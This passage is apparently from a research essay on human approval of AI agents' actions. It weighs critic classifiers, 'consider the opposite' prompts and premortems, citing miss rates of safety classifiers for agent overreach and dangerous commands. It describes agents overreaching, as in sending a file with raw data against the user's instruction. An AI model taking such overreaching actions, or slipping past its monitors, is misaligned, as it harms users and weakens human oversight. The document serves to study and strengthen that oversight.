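An experiment that measured refusal rates for both good and bad actions could show whether a constant objection prompts useful thought or only makes people refuse more. Useful thought should raise d′, approvers' ability to tell bad actions from good ones, while general caution should lower c, their threshold for refusing, and leave d′ unchanged. But calculating d′ from a single pair of rates assumes that suspicion varies as much among good actions as among bad ones, which may be false. Researchers could therefore add a comparison group of approvers who see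 no objection but are told to be more careful or are fined for unsafe approvals. If approvers who saw the objection refused more bad actions than this group but no more good ones, the objection had an effect that caution alone did not.

Approvers' reasons and actions are informative too. Chen and colleagues found that models that rejected a faulty recommendation named the actual fault in 98% of cases. An approver who refuses the auditor e-mail because "attachments are risky" has made the right decision without finding the problem. Researchers could also record whether approvers open the file, and repeat the test with the file locked. If the objection works by getting people to check, most of its benefit should disappear, although some approvers may still remember the instruction about totals. If it only makes them cautious, they should refuse about as often as before.

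Time spent is weaker evidence. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate. Their sensitivity improved the most between training and test, though, so they may have learned from the extra effort.

The proportion of bad requests in such an experiment also matters. Half of the requests Hossain and colleagues used were bad, which makes it practical to collect enough bad cases. If only 2% were bad, researchers would need 5,000 prompts to observe 100 decisions about bad actions. But people who expect half of the requests to be bad have good reason to refuse readily, so a criterion measured in those conditions may not apply to ordinary work.

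### When the critic does not object

An informative critic also gives the approver information by not objecting. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best way to use a yes-or-no alarm is to use two criteria, refusing more readily when there is an alarm and less readily when there is none. When the selective critic doesn't object, the risk falls from 2% to 0.4%, so it is reasonable for the approver to be somewhat less cautious.

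However, 0.4% is an average over all kinds of action. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests are e-mails with attachments, five of which are overreach, and that the other 15 bad actions are destructive commands. If the critic objects to all 15 commands but only one of the five e-mails, it still catches 16 of the 20 bad actions. But an e-mail that draws no objection has about a 4% chance of being bad, which is ten times the average and only slightly below the 5% chance before the critic reviewed it. An approver who has learned that the critic is usually right would check these e-mails less carefully, even though the critic misses most of the bad ones.

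Real critics are uneven in this way. Anthropic's earlier classifier missed 17% of real overreach but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tool calls from the classifier, to protect it from planted instructions, so it can't detect some faults. For example, if an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The lack of an objection is therefore no evidence about where the number came from.

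Critics may miss real errors more often than they raise false objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics assessed answers from other models, and in every pairing they endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. They did invent objections on programming problems, where they worked through the code incorrectly and then justified the wrong conclusion.

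Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied how people respond when an automated aid does not flag an image. Their 152 participants, who were not radiologists, searched mammograms for simulated cancers, which appeared in 10% of the images. The aid flagged two-thirds of the cancers and one-third of the healthy images. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged the image. The gap was larger when the aid stated that a cancer was absent or unlikely than when it showed no message.

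Some of this relaxation was justified, because the risk in an unflagged image was about 5%, half the base rate. The study had no group working without the aid, so it can't show how many cancers people would have found alone. In one of the four experiments the pattern reversed and people missed more cancers in flagged images, which the researchers could not explain. Still, the comparison between messages gives designers a reason to leave the space blank when a critic has no objection, instead of printing "no problems found".

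Even an approver who isn't reassured when the critic raises no objection may fail to catch the dangerous actions it misses. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the newer classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Some dangerous commands seem to be hard for both people and software to recognise, so multiplying the two miss rates would make a combined system look safer than it is.

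## Asking people to consider the opposite

When a critic misses a dangerous action, the approver has to think of any objection themselves. Since at least 1980, psychologists have tested whether it helps to ask people for reasons against their own judgment, using quiz questions, car prices, court cases and opinions about the death penalty. The experiments show the effect on people's estimates fairly clearly, but the effect on their confidence less clearly. None of them involved approving an agent's action, and few measured whether decisions improved.

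### Searching memory for support

The usual explanation for why such a request might help is that people who lean towards an answer search their memories mostly for facts that fit it. Those facts come to mind easily and agree with one another, so people feel surer than they should. An approver who is inclined to send report.csv may correctly recall that the auditor is waiting, that the auditor is on the approved list, and that last month's report went out without trouble. The instruction "summary totals only" may be in memory too, but none of these facts leads the approver to it. Asking for a reason against sending the file prompts the approver to search for facts like that instruction.

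If this account is right, asking people for supporting reasons should change little, because they look for those anyway. Asking for contrary reasons should lower their confidence or shift their estimates. A general appeal to be careful or fair should have less effect than asking for contrary reasons, since it doesn't tell people what to look for.

### Confidence in quiz answers

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and estimated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. People are well calibrated if these probabilities match their results, so that about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right, but most people are overconfident.

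In the first experiment, 68 volunteers recruited through a student newspaper answered ten questions in this way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. They had about three minutes per question.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions with reasons |
| - | - | - |
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
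| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of right answers at each confidence level. Resolution reflects how much more often people are right when they are confident than when they are unsure, so a higher number is better.

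Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, a statistically significant change. Only 2.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 4.0 came from a rise in correct answers, which was not significant and may have been due to chance. The improvement in resolution was not significant either.

The researchers also scored each probability by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.246 on the ordinary questions, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing every answer and always saying 50%. When they listed reasons, they scored 0.209. Two of the researchers had previously achieved a similar improvement in calibration by training 12 people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback after each session. Listing reasons worked without any feedback, which suggests that overconfidence comes partly from how people use what they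 know, not only from difficulty expressing doubt as a number.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason matters. Participants first answered 30 ordinary questions. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then gave a probability.

| Reasons requested | People analysed | Overconfidence, ordinary and with reasons | Calibration error, ordinary and with reasons |
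| - | - | - | - |
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made no difference, as the selective search account predicts. Among people who wrote a contrary reason, calibration error fell significantly, but overconfidence did not, and average confidence only dropped from 71.3% to 70.4%. This effect is surprisingly small, given that later researchers often cite the experiment as the demonstration that contrary reasons reduce overconfidence.

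Contrary reasons were also hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 people from that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, despite instructions to write contrary ones. The improvement in calibration remained significant when the researchers included them.

People who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, which surprised the researchers. Their contrary reasons often just qualified the supporting one or expressed doubt about it. Another 44 people, who gave a reason for each answer before choosing, showed no improvement. A prompt that shows the agent's case for an action and then asks the approver for an objection also presents both sides, so it may not help either. The approver might raise a minor reservation about the agent's reason ("the auditor may not need it today") and never think about what is in the file.

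In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave an average of 18.3 reasons for the various answers and 13.4 against them. Their confidence rose with the combined strength of the reasons for the answer they chose (correlation 0.56), but was almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against that answer (0.00) or for the other one (0.03). The researchers interpret this to mean that having to list contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but people still judge each particular answer by the support for it.

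In signal detection terms, that would mainly be a change of criterion. An approver who behaved the same way would give a strong objection no more weight than a weak one.

### Forecasts by people with a stake in the result

An approver waiting for an agent to finish a job wants the action to be fine, whereas quiz participants have no stake in which answer is right. Lawyers are a useful comparison because they also want a particular outcome. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, followed 481 American lawyers, each of whom had picked a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers stated the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated their chance of doing at least that well. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of them to think first of reasons they might fall short.

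Average confidence was 64.3% both among the 212 lawyers who received this request and among the 269 who did not. The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases, so as a group they were overconfident by more than seven points, and the request did not reduce their overconfidence.

Still, the result conflicts less with the quiz experiments than it appears to. The published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way, so the study could have missed a drop in confidence as small as the 0.9 or 2.3 points in the quizzes. It does rule out a drop large enough to eliminate the lawyers' overconfidence.

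Among lawyers who put their chances of winning below about 45%, those who had considered reasons for failure did appear better calibrated: their forecasts were realistic, while the others' were too pessimistic. But the two groups made nearly the same forecasts, averaging 27.8% and 26.4%, and differed in how often they went on to win. With only 27 and 38 lawyers in the groups, that difference is more likely due to chance than to the request to consider reasons for failure.

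Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers' commitment to their own cases makes them resistant. In earlier experiments, people who had to argue one side of an invented dispute became less biased after thinking about the weaknesses of their position. Alternatively, the lawyers may have already considered the reasons they gave. Many concerned weak evidence, unpredictable juries and difficult witnesses, which lawyers usually think about when preparing for trial. If so, asking for contrary reasons should help most when people have relevant knowledge that they have not yet considered. This may often be true of approvers who answer a prompt within seconds. However, 18 of the lawyers declined to give any reasons, even though they had far more time than someone facing an approval prompt.

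The same researchers cite two other attempts that failed. In a 1996 experiment by Allwood and Granhag, arguments against people's chosen answers did not improve calibration. In a 2000 study, pessimistic scenarios did not reduce unwarranted optimism in personal predictions.

A direct replication also failed. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became less overconfident about an upcoming exam, and planned more realistically for it, after listing reasons why they might do poorly. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) tried to repeat this and found neither effect. The abstract of this conference poster gives no sample size or other figures, so the result should not count for much alone. It is consistent with the study of lawyers, though that study was a new application of the technique rather than a replication.

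### Estimates that start from a suggested number

Asking people to consider the opposite works better against anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman, people first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number from a wheel of fortune. They then estimated the percentage, giving an average of 45% if the number was 65 and 25% if it was 10. An agent that proposes a $400 refund gives its approver a similar anchor. Prizes for accuracy and explicit warnings about anchoring have not removed the bias.

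Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the effect of asking for contrary reasons on 60 car mechanics and dealers who did not know they were in an experiment. A man brought a ten-year-old Opel to their workplace and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks to some experts and 5,000 to others, then asked for their own estimate. With half of the experts, before asking for the estimate, he said a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low) and asked for reasons against it.

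Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested a simpler version online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' e-mails, after considering whether it should be more or less than either 2 or 90 days. They also rated a fictional employee's performance from 0 to 100 after seeing a low or high number. Before answering, some had to type two reasons why the number they had seen was inappropriate.

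| Average answer | After a low number | After a high number | Gap |
| - | - | - | - |
| Car price in marks, no reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Car price in marks, reasons against | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |
| Days to answer an e-mail, no reasons | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
| Days to answer an e-mail, two reasons against | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
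| Performance rating, two reasons against | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

If anchors had no influence, the gaps would be zero. Considering contrary reasons shrank the gap by 67% for car prices, 31% for e-mails and 47% for performance ratings. The car study had only 15 experts in each group, so its figure is the least precise. The British study had about 300 people in each group, and all four of its comparisons were significant.

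Nagtegaal and colleagues describe their study as a replication, but it repeated only the anchoring experiments, which other researchers had first run in Italy. They found anchoring again, and it was considerably stronger in Britain. The request for two reasons was new, so its success extends earlier work on contrary reasons rather than replicating a particular experiment. The effect of the request also varied between groups. For example, managers did not significantly lower their answers after giving reasons against the 90-day limit, while other employees did, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

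In both studies, however, the request contained a hint. The car experts heard that someone else disagreed with the price. The British participants had to explain why 90 days might be too long, which could suggest that it was. Neither study had a group that received the hint without having to give reasons, so we can't tell how much of the change came from searching memory. Mussweiler and colleagues found some evidence that searching mattered, because experts who gave more arguments against the high price also gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39). But that correlation fell short of the usual standard of significance, and there was no reliable relation for the low price.

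Their second study, with 31 students, raises a different difficulty. The students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate they considered a figure of 20% or 80%, which they believed a machine had picked at random. One group listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and a third listed none. The researchers converted the estimates to standard deviations from the average:

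| | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it would not |
| - | - | - | - |
| After 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| After 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Listing arguments moved the students' estimates in the direction of the arguments, whichever number they had seen. The difference between the rows did not shrink significantly. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event ended up below the average, and those who saw 20% and argued for it ended up above. With about ten people per group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that listing arguments shifts estimates in one direction, whether or not the right answer lies that way. The shift cancels the anchor's effect if the two are equal and opposite, but it creates a bias if there was none before. Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a note that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was accurate.

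Most actions that AI agents propose are proper, so approving them is usually right. Asking approvers for reasons against every action moves them toward the right decision only for the few actions that are bad.

The evidence from anchoring also doesn't settle whether selective search is the cause. *Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 388 people who estimated quantities such as the weight of a donkey. Those who had just estimated an elephant's weight gave higher answers than those who had just estimated a fox's. If selective search caused this, asking only whether an elephant weighs more than a donkey should have had a similar effect, because that question also makes people think about how the two animals are alike. It had no detectable effect. The researchers say their results better fit a rival theory, in which the first number changes how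 large other numbers on the same scale seem, but they allow that comparing two animals may differ from comparing an animal with a number.

They also found two ways to weaken the anchor without asking people for arguments. Estimating a second animal from the other end of the range reduced the influence of the first. Asking people beforehand to estimate both animals and imagine the values on a scale left no detectable anchoring. Nobody looked for reasons, so this did not test considering the opposite. But these results suggest that an approver facing a $400 refund might benefit as much from seeing that refunds normally range from $20 to $80 as from having to argue against the figure.

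### Evidence that people would like to dismiss

Approvers sometimes see evidence against an action and explain it away. A user who is keen to finish might decide that a warning about raw rows refers to some other file. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that agreed with its view more convincing and reported holding that view more strongly afterwards, so the same mixed evidence seemed to push the two sides further apart.

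In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested remedies for biased judgment in two experiments with a modest sample of 150 people. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence about a social issue, and the other examined how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

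In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. The instruction to be fair put at least as much pressure on people to appear unbiased, so it should have worked at least as well if participants had merely been trying to please the researchers. The result fits the prediction that people need to know what to look for, and it counts against prompts that only say "Please review this action carefully."

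The changed materials are also relevant to approval prompts because they required no instruction. Participants became less biased when what they read made the other possibility easier to see. Hossain and colleagues took a similar approach by designing a screen that displays the user's restriction with the request.

Later work casts doubt on part of the problem the 1984 experiments were designed to solve. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 death-penalty study as one of three large survey experiments and randomly assigned the evidence each person read. They found that evidence against people's views did not make them hold those views more strongly. In the 1979 study, everyone read both sides and participants reported their own shifts in belief, which made it harder to tell what effect the evidence had.

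This suggests that putting counterevidence on an approval prompt is unlikely to make approvers more determined to allow the action. They may still look for faults more readily in unwelcome facts than in welcome ones, and the 1984 instruction reduced this one-sided reading.

### Does asking for many reasons backfire?

Designers often see advice to ask people for only a few contrary reasons. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two, partly because of a 2002 experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker on hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew the outcome all along. In that experiment, listing two reasons reduced the bias, but listing ten did not. The proposed explanation is that people who struggle to find a tenth reason take the difficulty as a sign that their original view was right.

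That explanation relies on the ease-of-retrieval effect. In the classic experiments, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 1991, people recalled either a few or many times they had been assertive and then rated how assertive they were. Those who recalled many supposedly rated themselves lower, because the examples had been hard to recall.

The effect has not replicated well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog that criticises weak evidence in psychology, describes two failures. Yeager and colleagues repeated 12 experiments in large national samples, and only the assertiveness study, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication, which also failed.

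By contrast, a 2018 meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies by Weingarten and Hutchinson found a moderate effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index reanalysed their data and argues that the correction was inadequate. Seven results from samples of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the estimate, and six came from a single dissertation that the meta-analysis had split into small parts. When larger studies received more weight, the estimated effect was close to zero, with a correlation of about 0.01.

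The blog's meta-analysis of published work found significant results in 83% of 128 studies, although its model implied that only about 8% of all such tests would produce them. That gap suggests that many failed experiments went unpublished. These calculations come from one determined critic, and corrections for missing studies depend on assumptions that others may dispute. The critic accepts that some versions of the effect may be real, such as people judging their memory of an event to be worse after trying to recall many details of it. But the two direct replications don't depend on these corrections, and they are good reason to doubt the general effect.

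According to the same post, Sanna retracted eight articles under suspicion of fraud, including one on ease of retrieval. The retractions do not show that anything was wrong with the 2002 experiment on hindsight or the 2004 experiment on exams, but they do mean that both need support from independent researchers. The one attempt described above to reproduce the exam result failed.

Two older results also give some evidence against the idea that more reasons do harm. Participants in the first quiz experiment had to write down every reason they could think of, and their calibration improved more than that of people who wrote only one. The car experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to move further from it. Neither result is a proper test, because the researchers did not assign anyone to produce ten reasons, and the quiz participants wrote only about three on average.

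Designers should therefore probably treat the warning about backfiring as unproven. A simpler argument for asking for only one or two reasons is that more would take too long. When Nagtegaal and colleagues informally tested their request on six people, most found the first two reasons easy and the third harder.

### From estimates to decisions

The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measured. Munnich and colleagues tried to repeat an earlier experiment on contrary reasons, while the studies of lawyers and public employees applied the technique to new tasks.

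| What researchers measured | Effect of considering the opposite | Later tests |
| - | - | - |
| Anchoring | Estimates moved away from the suggested number | Worked in a large new application, but did not remove the bias |
| Confidence | Slightly better calibration on quiz questions | No change among lawyers; a direct replication failed for exam predictions |
| Interpretation of evidence | Less bias than after an instruction to be fair | The original polarisation did not recur in a later experiment, which did not test the remedy |
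| Accuracy of decisions | No significant improvement on quiz questions | Few experiments measured it |

Accuracy matters most for approval, but the evidence that considering the opposite improves it is the weakest. In the second quiz experiment, the share of right answers among people who wrote a contrary reason rose from 63.8% to 65.3%, which was not a significant change. They had chosen an answer before writing the reason, though some crossed it out and changed it. The British study could not measure accuracy because there is no correct number of days for answering an e-mail.

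The car experts' estimates can be compared with an independent valuation, which put the Opel at 3,300 marks if its owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 if someone bought it from one. Contrary reasons lowered the average estimate after the high price from 3,563 to 3,130, slightly closer to 3,300 but further from 4,500. They raised the average after the low price from 2,520 to 2,783, closer to both valuations. Reducing anchoring therefore did not always make the estimates more accurate.

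An approver must also answer yes or no, so a small change in confidence often doesn't change the decision. With the costs in the earlier example, refusing is the better choice once the risk exceeds 4.8%. An approver who is 98% sure that report.csv is fine sees a risk of 2%. If writing down a contrary reason lowered their confidence by 0.9 points, as it did on average in the second quiz experiment, they would see a risk of 2.9% and still allow the e-mail. A drop of 2.3 points, as in the first experiment, would raise the risk to 4.3%, which is still below the 4.8% threshold.

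People already close to the threshold might change their answers, but they would do so for proper actions as well as bad ones unless they found better reasons when the action was bad. They could sometimes find such reasons. For example, an approver who remembers typing "summary totals only" may go from 98% sure that the action is proper to almost certain that the file needs checking. Quiz experiments could easily miss a large benefit that arises in only a few cases, because they average over many questions on which most people have no such fact to recall.

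## Imagining that the plan has failed

People often struggle to argue against their own judgment, as some of the quiz participants and lawyers did. A premortem may make this easier, because people who have to assume that the plan has failed are expected to find fault with it. Organisations around the world use the method, but Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on it thin. As late as 2015, *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* discussed premortems as a possible remedy for overconfidence but reported no empirical evidence on them.

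### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the method for project teams. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

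Klein's main concern is that people with doubts stay silent while a team is planning. In one example, a team was preparing new algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. Its developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another, an executive warned that there was too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

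In both stories someone already knew about the problem, and the premortem got them to tell the others. An approver usually decides alone, with no colleagues to offend and nobody else's knowledge to draw on. A premortem can help them only if imagining failure changes how they think on their own.

### Certain failure and one-sided reasons

The question has two ingredients. It treats failure as certain, and it asks only for reasons for failure. Designers could use either without the other, as these illustrative questions about the auditor e-mail show:

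| Reasons requested | Outcome still open | Outcome treated as known |
| - | - | - |
| For failure | What could go wrong if this e-mail goes out? | It is tomorrow, and sending this e-mail was a disaster. Why? |
| For success | Why should this e-mail be fine? | It is tomorrow, and the e-mail did exactly what you wanted. Why? |
| For either | What are the reasons for and against sending it? | It is tomorrow. How did the e-mail turn out, and why? |

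The disaster question in the top row is a premortem. Munnich and colleagues could not reproduce the exam experiment, which asked students why they might do poorly. That question leaves the outcome open, while a premortem assumes the plan has failed, so the failed replication is not direct evidence against premortems.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the effect of treating a plan's failure as certain. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, so the extra drop probably came from assuming that the plan had failed.

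*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, compared imagined failure with imagined success. The 53 students read an e-mail from their university's IT department that described a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, another did the same for complete success, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then rated their confidence again. Confidence fell more after imagined failure (p = 0.024), and only that group differed from the students who did the unrelated task. Treating an outcome as certain therefore seems to lower confidence only if the outcome is bad. Each group had only about 18 people, so the reported effect of 0.81 standard deviations is very imprecise.

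In a second experiment, with 43 students, people who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did one in a group. That is mildly encouraging for approvers, who work alone. But the students didn't have to worry about displeasing a boss, and an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Some of the benefit may come without imagining a failure. In the four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned a task from the finished goal back to the first step predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards. In the fourth experiment, their predictions were also less biased. Working backwards seems to have drawn their attention to interruptions and obstacles, although nobody had told them that anything went wrong.

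### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein cited one study for his method, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already occurred. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

As Collins points out, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the study does not support the word "correctly".

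The difference matters for an approver. Someone who could normally think of three things wrong with the auditor e-mail would think of about four with a 30% increase. The fourth counts as one extra reason whether it is "the auditor's inbox may be full", which doesn't help them, or "the file may contain raw rows", which may help them prevent a leak.

Later accounts repeat Klein's version. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) says that the exercise helps people identify reasons "correctly", and a textbook from the City University of New York describes a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons for success or failure. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a set of instructions for running premortems with an AI agent, is more careful. It states that the 30% figure measures the number of reasons and that "30% better decisions" is a misreading.

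### More reasons, and better ones

Even the increase in the number of reasons is not reliable when a premortem is compared with another question about failure. Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with asking people to describe a worst-case scenario. Among 72 people reviewing their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons did not differ significantly. Among 82 people reviewing a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons in response to the two questions.

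The best evidence on quality comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation comparing premortems with brainstorming. Gallop and Bischoff published the experiment in 2016, and Collins describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in one of the two methods. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a weapon near its target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

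A panel of senior faculty scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which method each team had used. An idea counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both measures. The premortem teams found more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had foreseen the serious risks that the project had missed. The premortem teams did better at this too.

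That last comparison is especially useful because it tests the teams' ideas against something that happened. Still, 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, and all the teams worked on the same scenario. Brainstorming is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't ask people to assume failure or to focus only on finding faults. Simply asking for objections might have worked as well as asking people to imagine failure.

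Another problem is that the torpedo plan had real hidden flaws, and nobody tested whether the teams would find equally plausible flaws in a sound plan. A premortem always prompts an answer because it assumes that something went wrong. Even if a file holds only totals, an approver can explain an imaginary disaster, for instance by supposing that someone broke into the auditor's e-mail account. Like an objection from a critic that objects to every request, that explanation is not evidence against the action until the approver checks it.

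*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes in detail what a premortem produces. Their six-person team was designing a service that would lend tablets through libraries and connect beginners with human tutors. They ran two premortems, one on using the tablet and one on borrowing and returning it. In each, members spent two minutes alone writing down failures, shared and grouped them, and then spent another two minutes on solutions.

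In about an hour and a half they listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before. Some failures were mundane, such as a borrower crushing the tablet by putting it in the library's returns box. Others made the team reconsider its assumptions. For example, they had worked only with library staff who were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme. But the exercise had no comparison group, and six people might have found many of these ideas in any 90-minute discussion of risks. The team also warns that a premortem can miss risks and should not replace more deliberate methods where the hazards are high.

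### Lower confidence and outside causes

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer reported the largest tests of premortems, with 2,345 people, in *Problems with Premortems* (2021). They preregistered the three main studies, recording their plans in advance. In these studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set health goals. Another 85 solved anagrams in a pilot.

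Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined a bad outcome, a good outcome or an outcome not specified as good or bad, depending on their group, and listed at least two reasons for it. The others did no exercise. All participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction. They also rated how well they expected to do.

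The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Together with the two smaller experiments, this result makes lower confidence the best-supported effect of a premortem. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and a premortem may also lower confidence in sound plans.

The drop in confidence may also be brief. Collins reports that in the lockdown experiment, students' confidence rose again once they had thought of solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. The renewed confidence is reasonable if the solutions would work. But an approver might imagine a leak, decide that the auditor would probably delete the rows, and feel better about sending them, which would undo whatever good the exercise did.

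Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who did a premortem blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. The researchers call this self-serving, though some of it may be realistic, since luck can ruin a good basketball prediction. But it makes the exercise less useful, because people can do little about bad luck.

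An approver who did the same with the auditor e-mail would blame the auditor's poor security rather than their own failure to open the file. A question such as "What did you forget to check?" might lead to more useful answers.

People do not always look for outside causes when they imagine failure. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 people, near the start of year-long projects. The reasons the teams gave for imagined failure were mainly about carrying out the design, communication within the team, and making the game too complex. Teams planning their own work together may find it harder to blame luck. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the premortem made them more or less self-critical.

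### From reasons to results

Thinking of a problem is apparently not enough to make people act on it. The game developers listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them, yet few teams made their games simpler, even though complexity was one of their main worries. Gandhi and colleagues similarly found no difference between their groups in how much people did to improve their results.

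The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial with military cadets, reported in *Premortem light* (2016). In the trial, 48 cadets (52 according to a later account) from a university officer-training programme worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, were less likely to become fixated while solving problems, and made significantly fewer errors. The course took no longer overall.

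This trial measured what people did under time pressure, which makes it more relevant to approval than the studies of confidence. It also compared each team with itself, so the result can't be due to better teams having received the premortem. But the cadets knew when they were using a new technique and may have tried harder. They also carried out their own plans, whereas an approver judges an agent's plan or action.

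Any structured discussion beforehand might have helped. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, asked 119 three-person teams to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. Some teams first discussed five questions about what they expected, what they wanted to achieve, what could help, what could hinder them, and what they would do. Those teams tended to perform better. Only one of the questions was about obstacles, and the researchers present the exercise as a more success-oriented alternative to the premortem. To show that imagining failure itself improves results, an experiment would have to compare it with another discussion of the same length.

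Premortems could also make results worse by stopping plans that should go ahead. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used the method on government strategy, warn that participants may water down a plan or drag out the process in a futile effort to remove all risk. Klein seems to recognise the danger, since a course he teaches, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes a "Double-Barreled" version meant to balance risk against inaction. For the auditor request, that could mean also imagining that the totals never arrived and the audit was late. None of the experiments measured how often a premortem led people to abandon a sound plan, so we can't infer from them how it would affect the legitimate approval rate.

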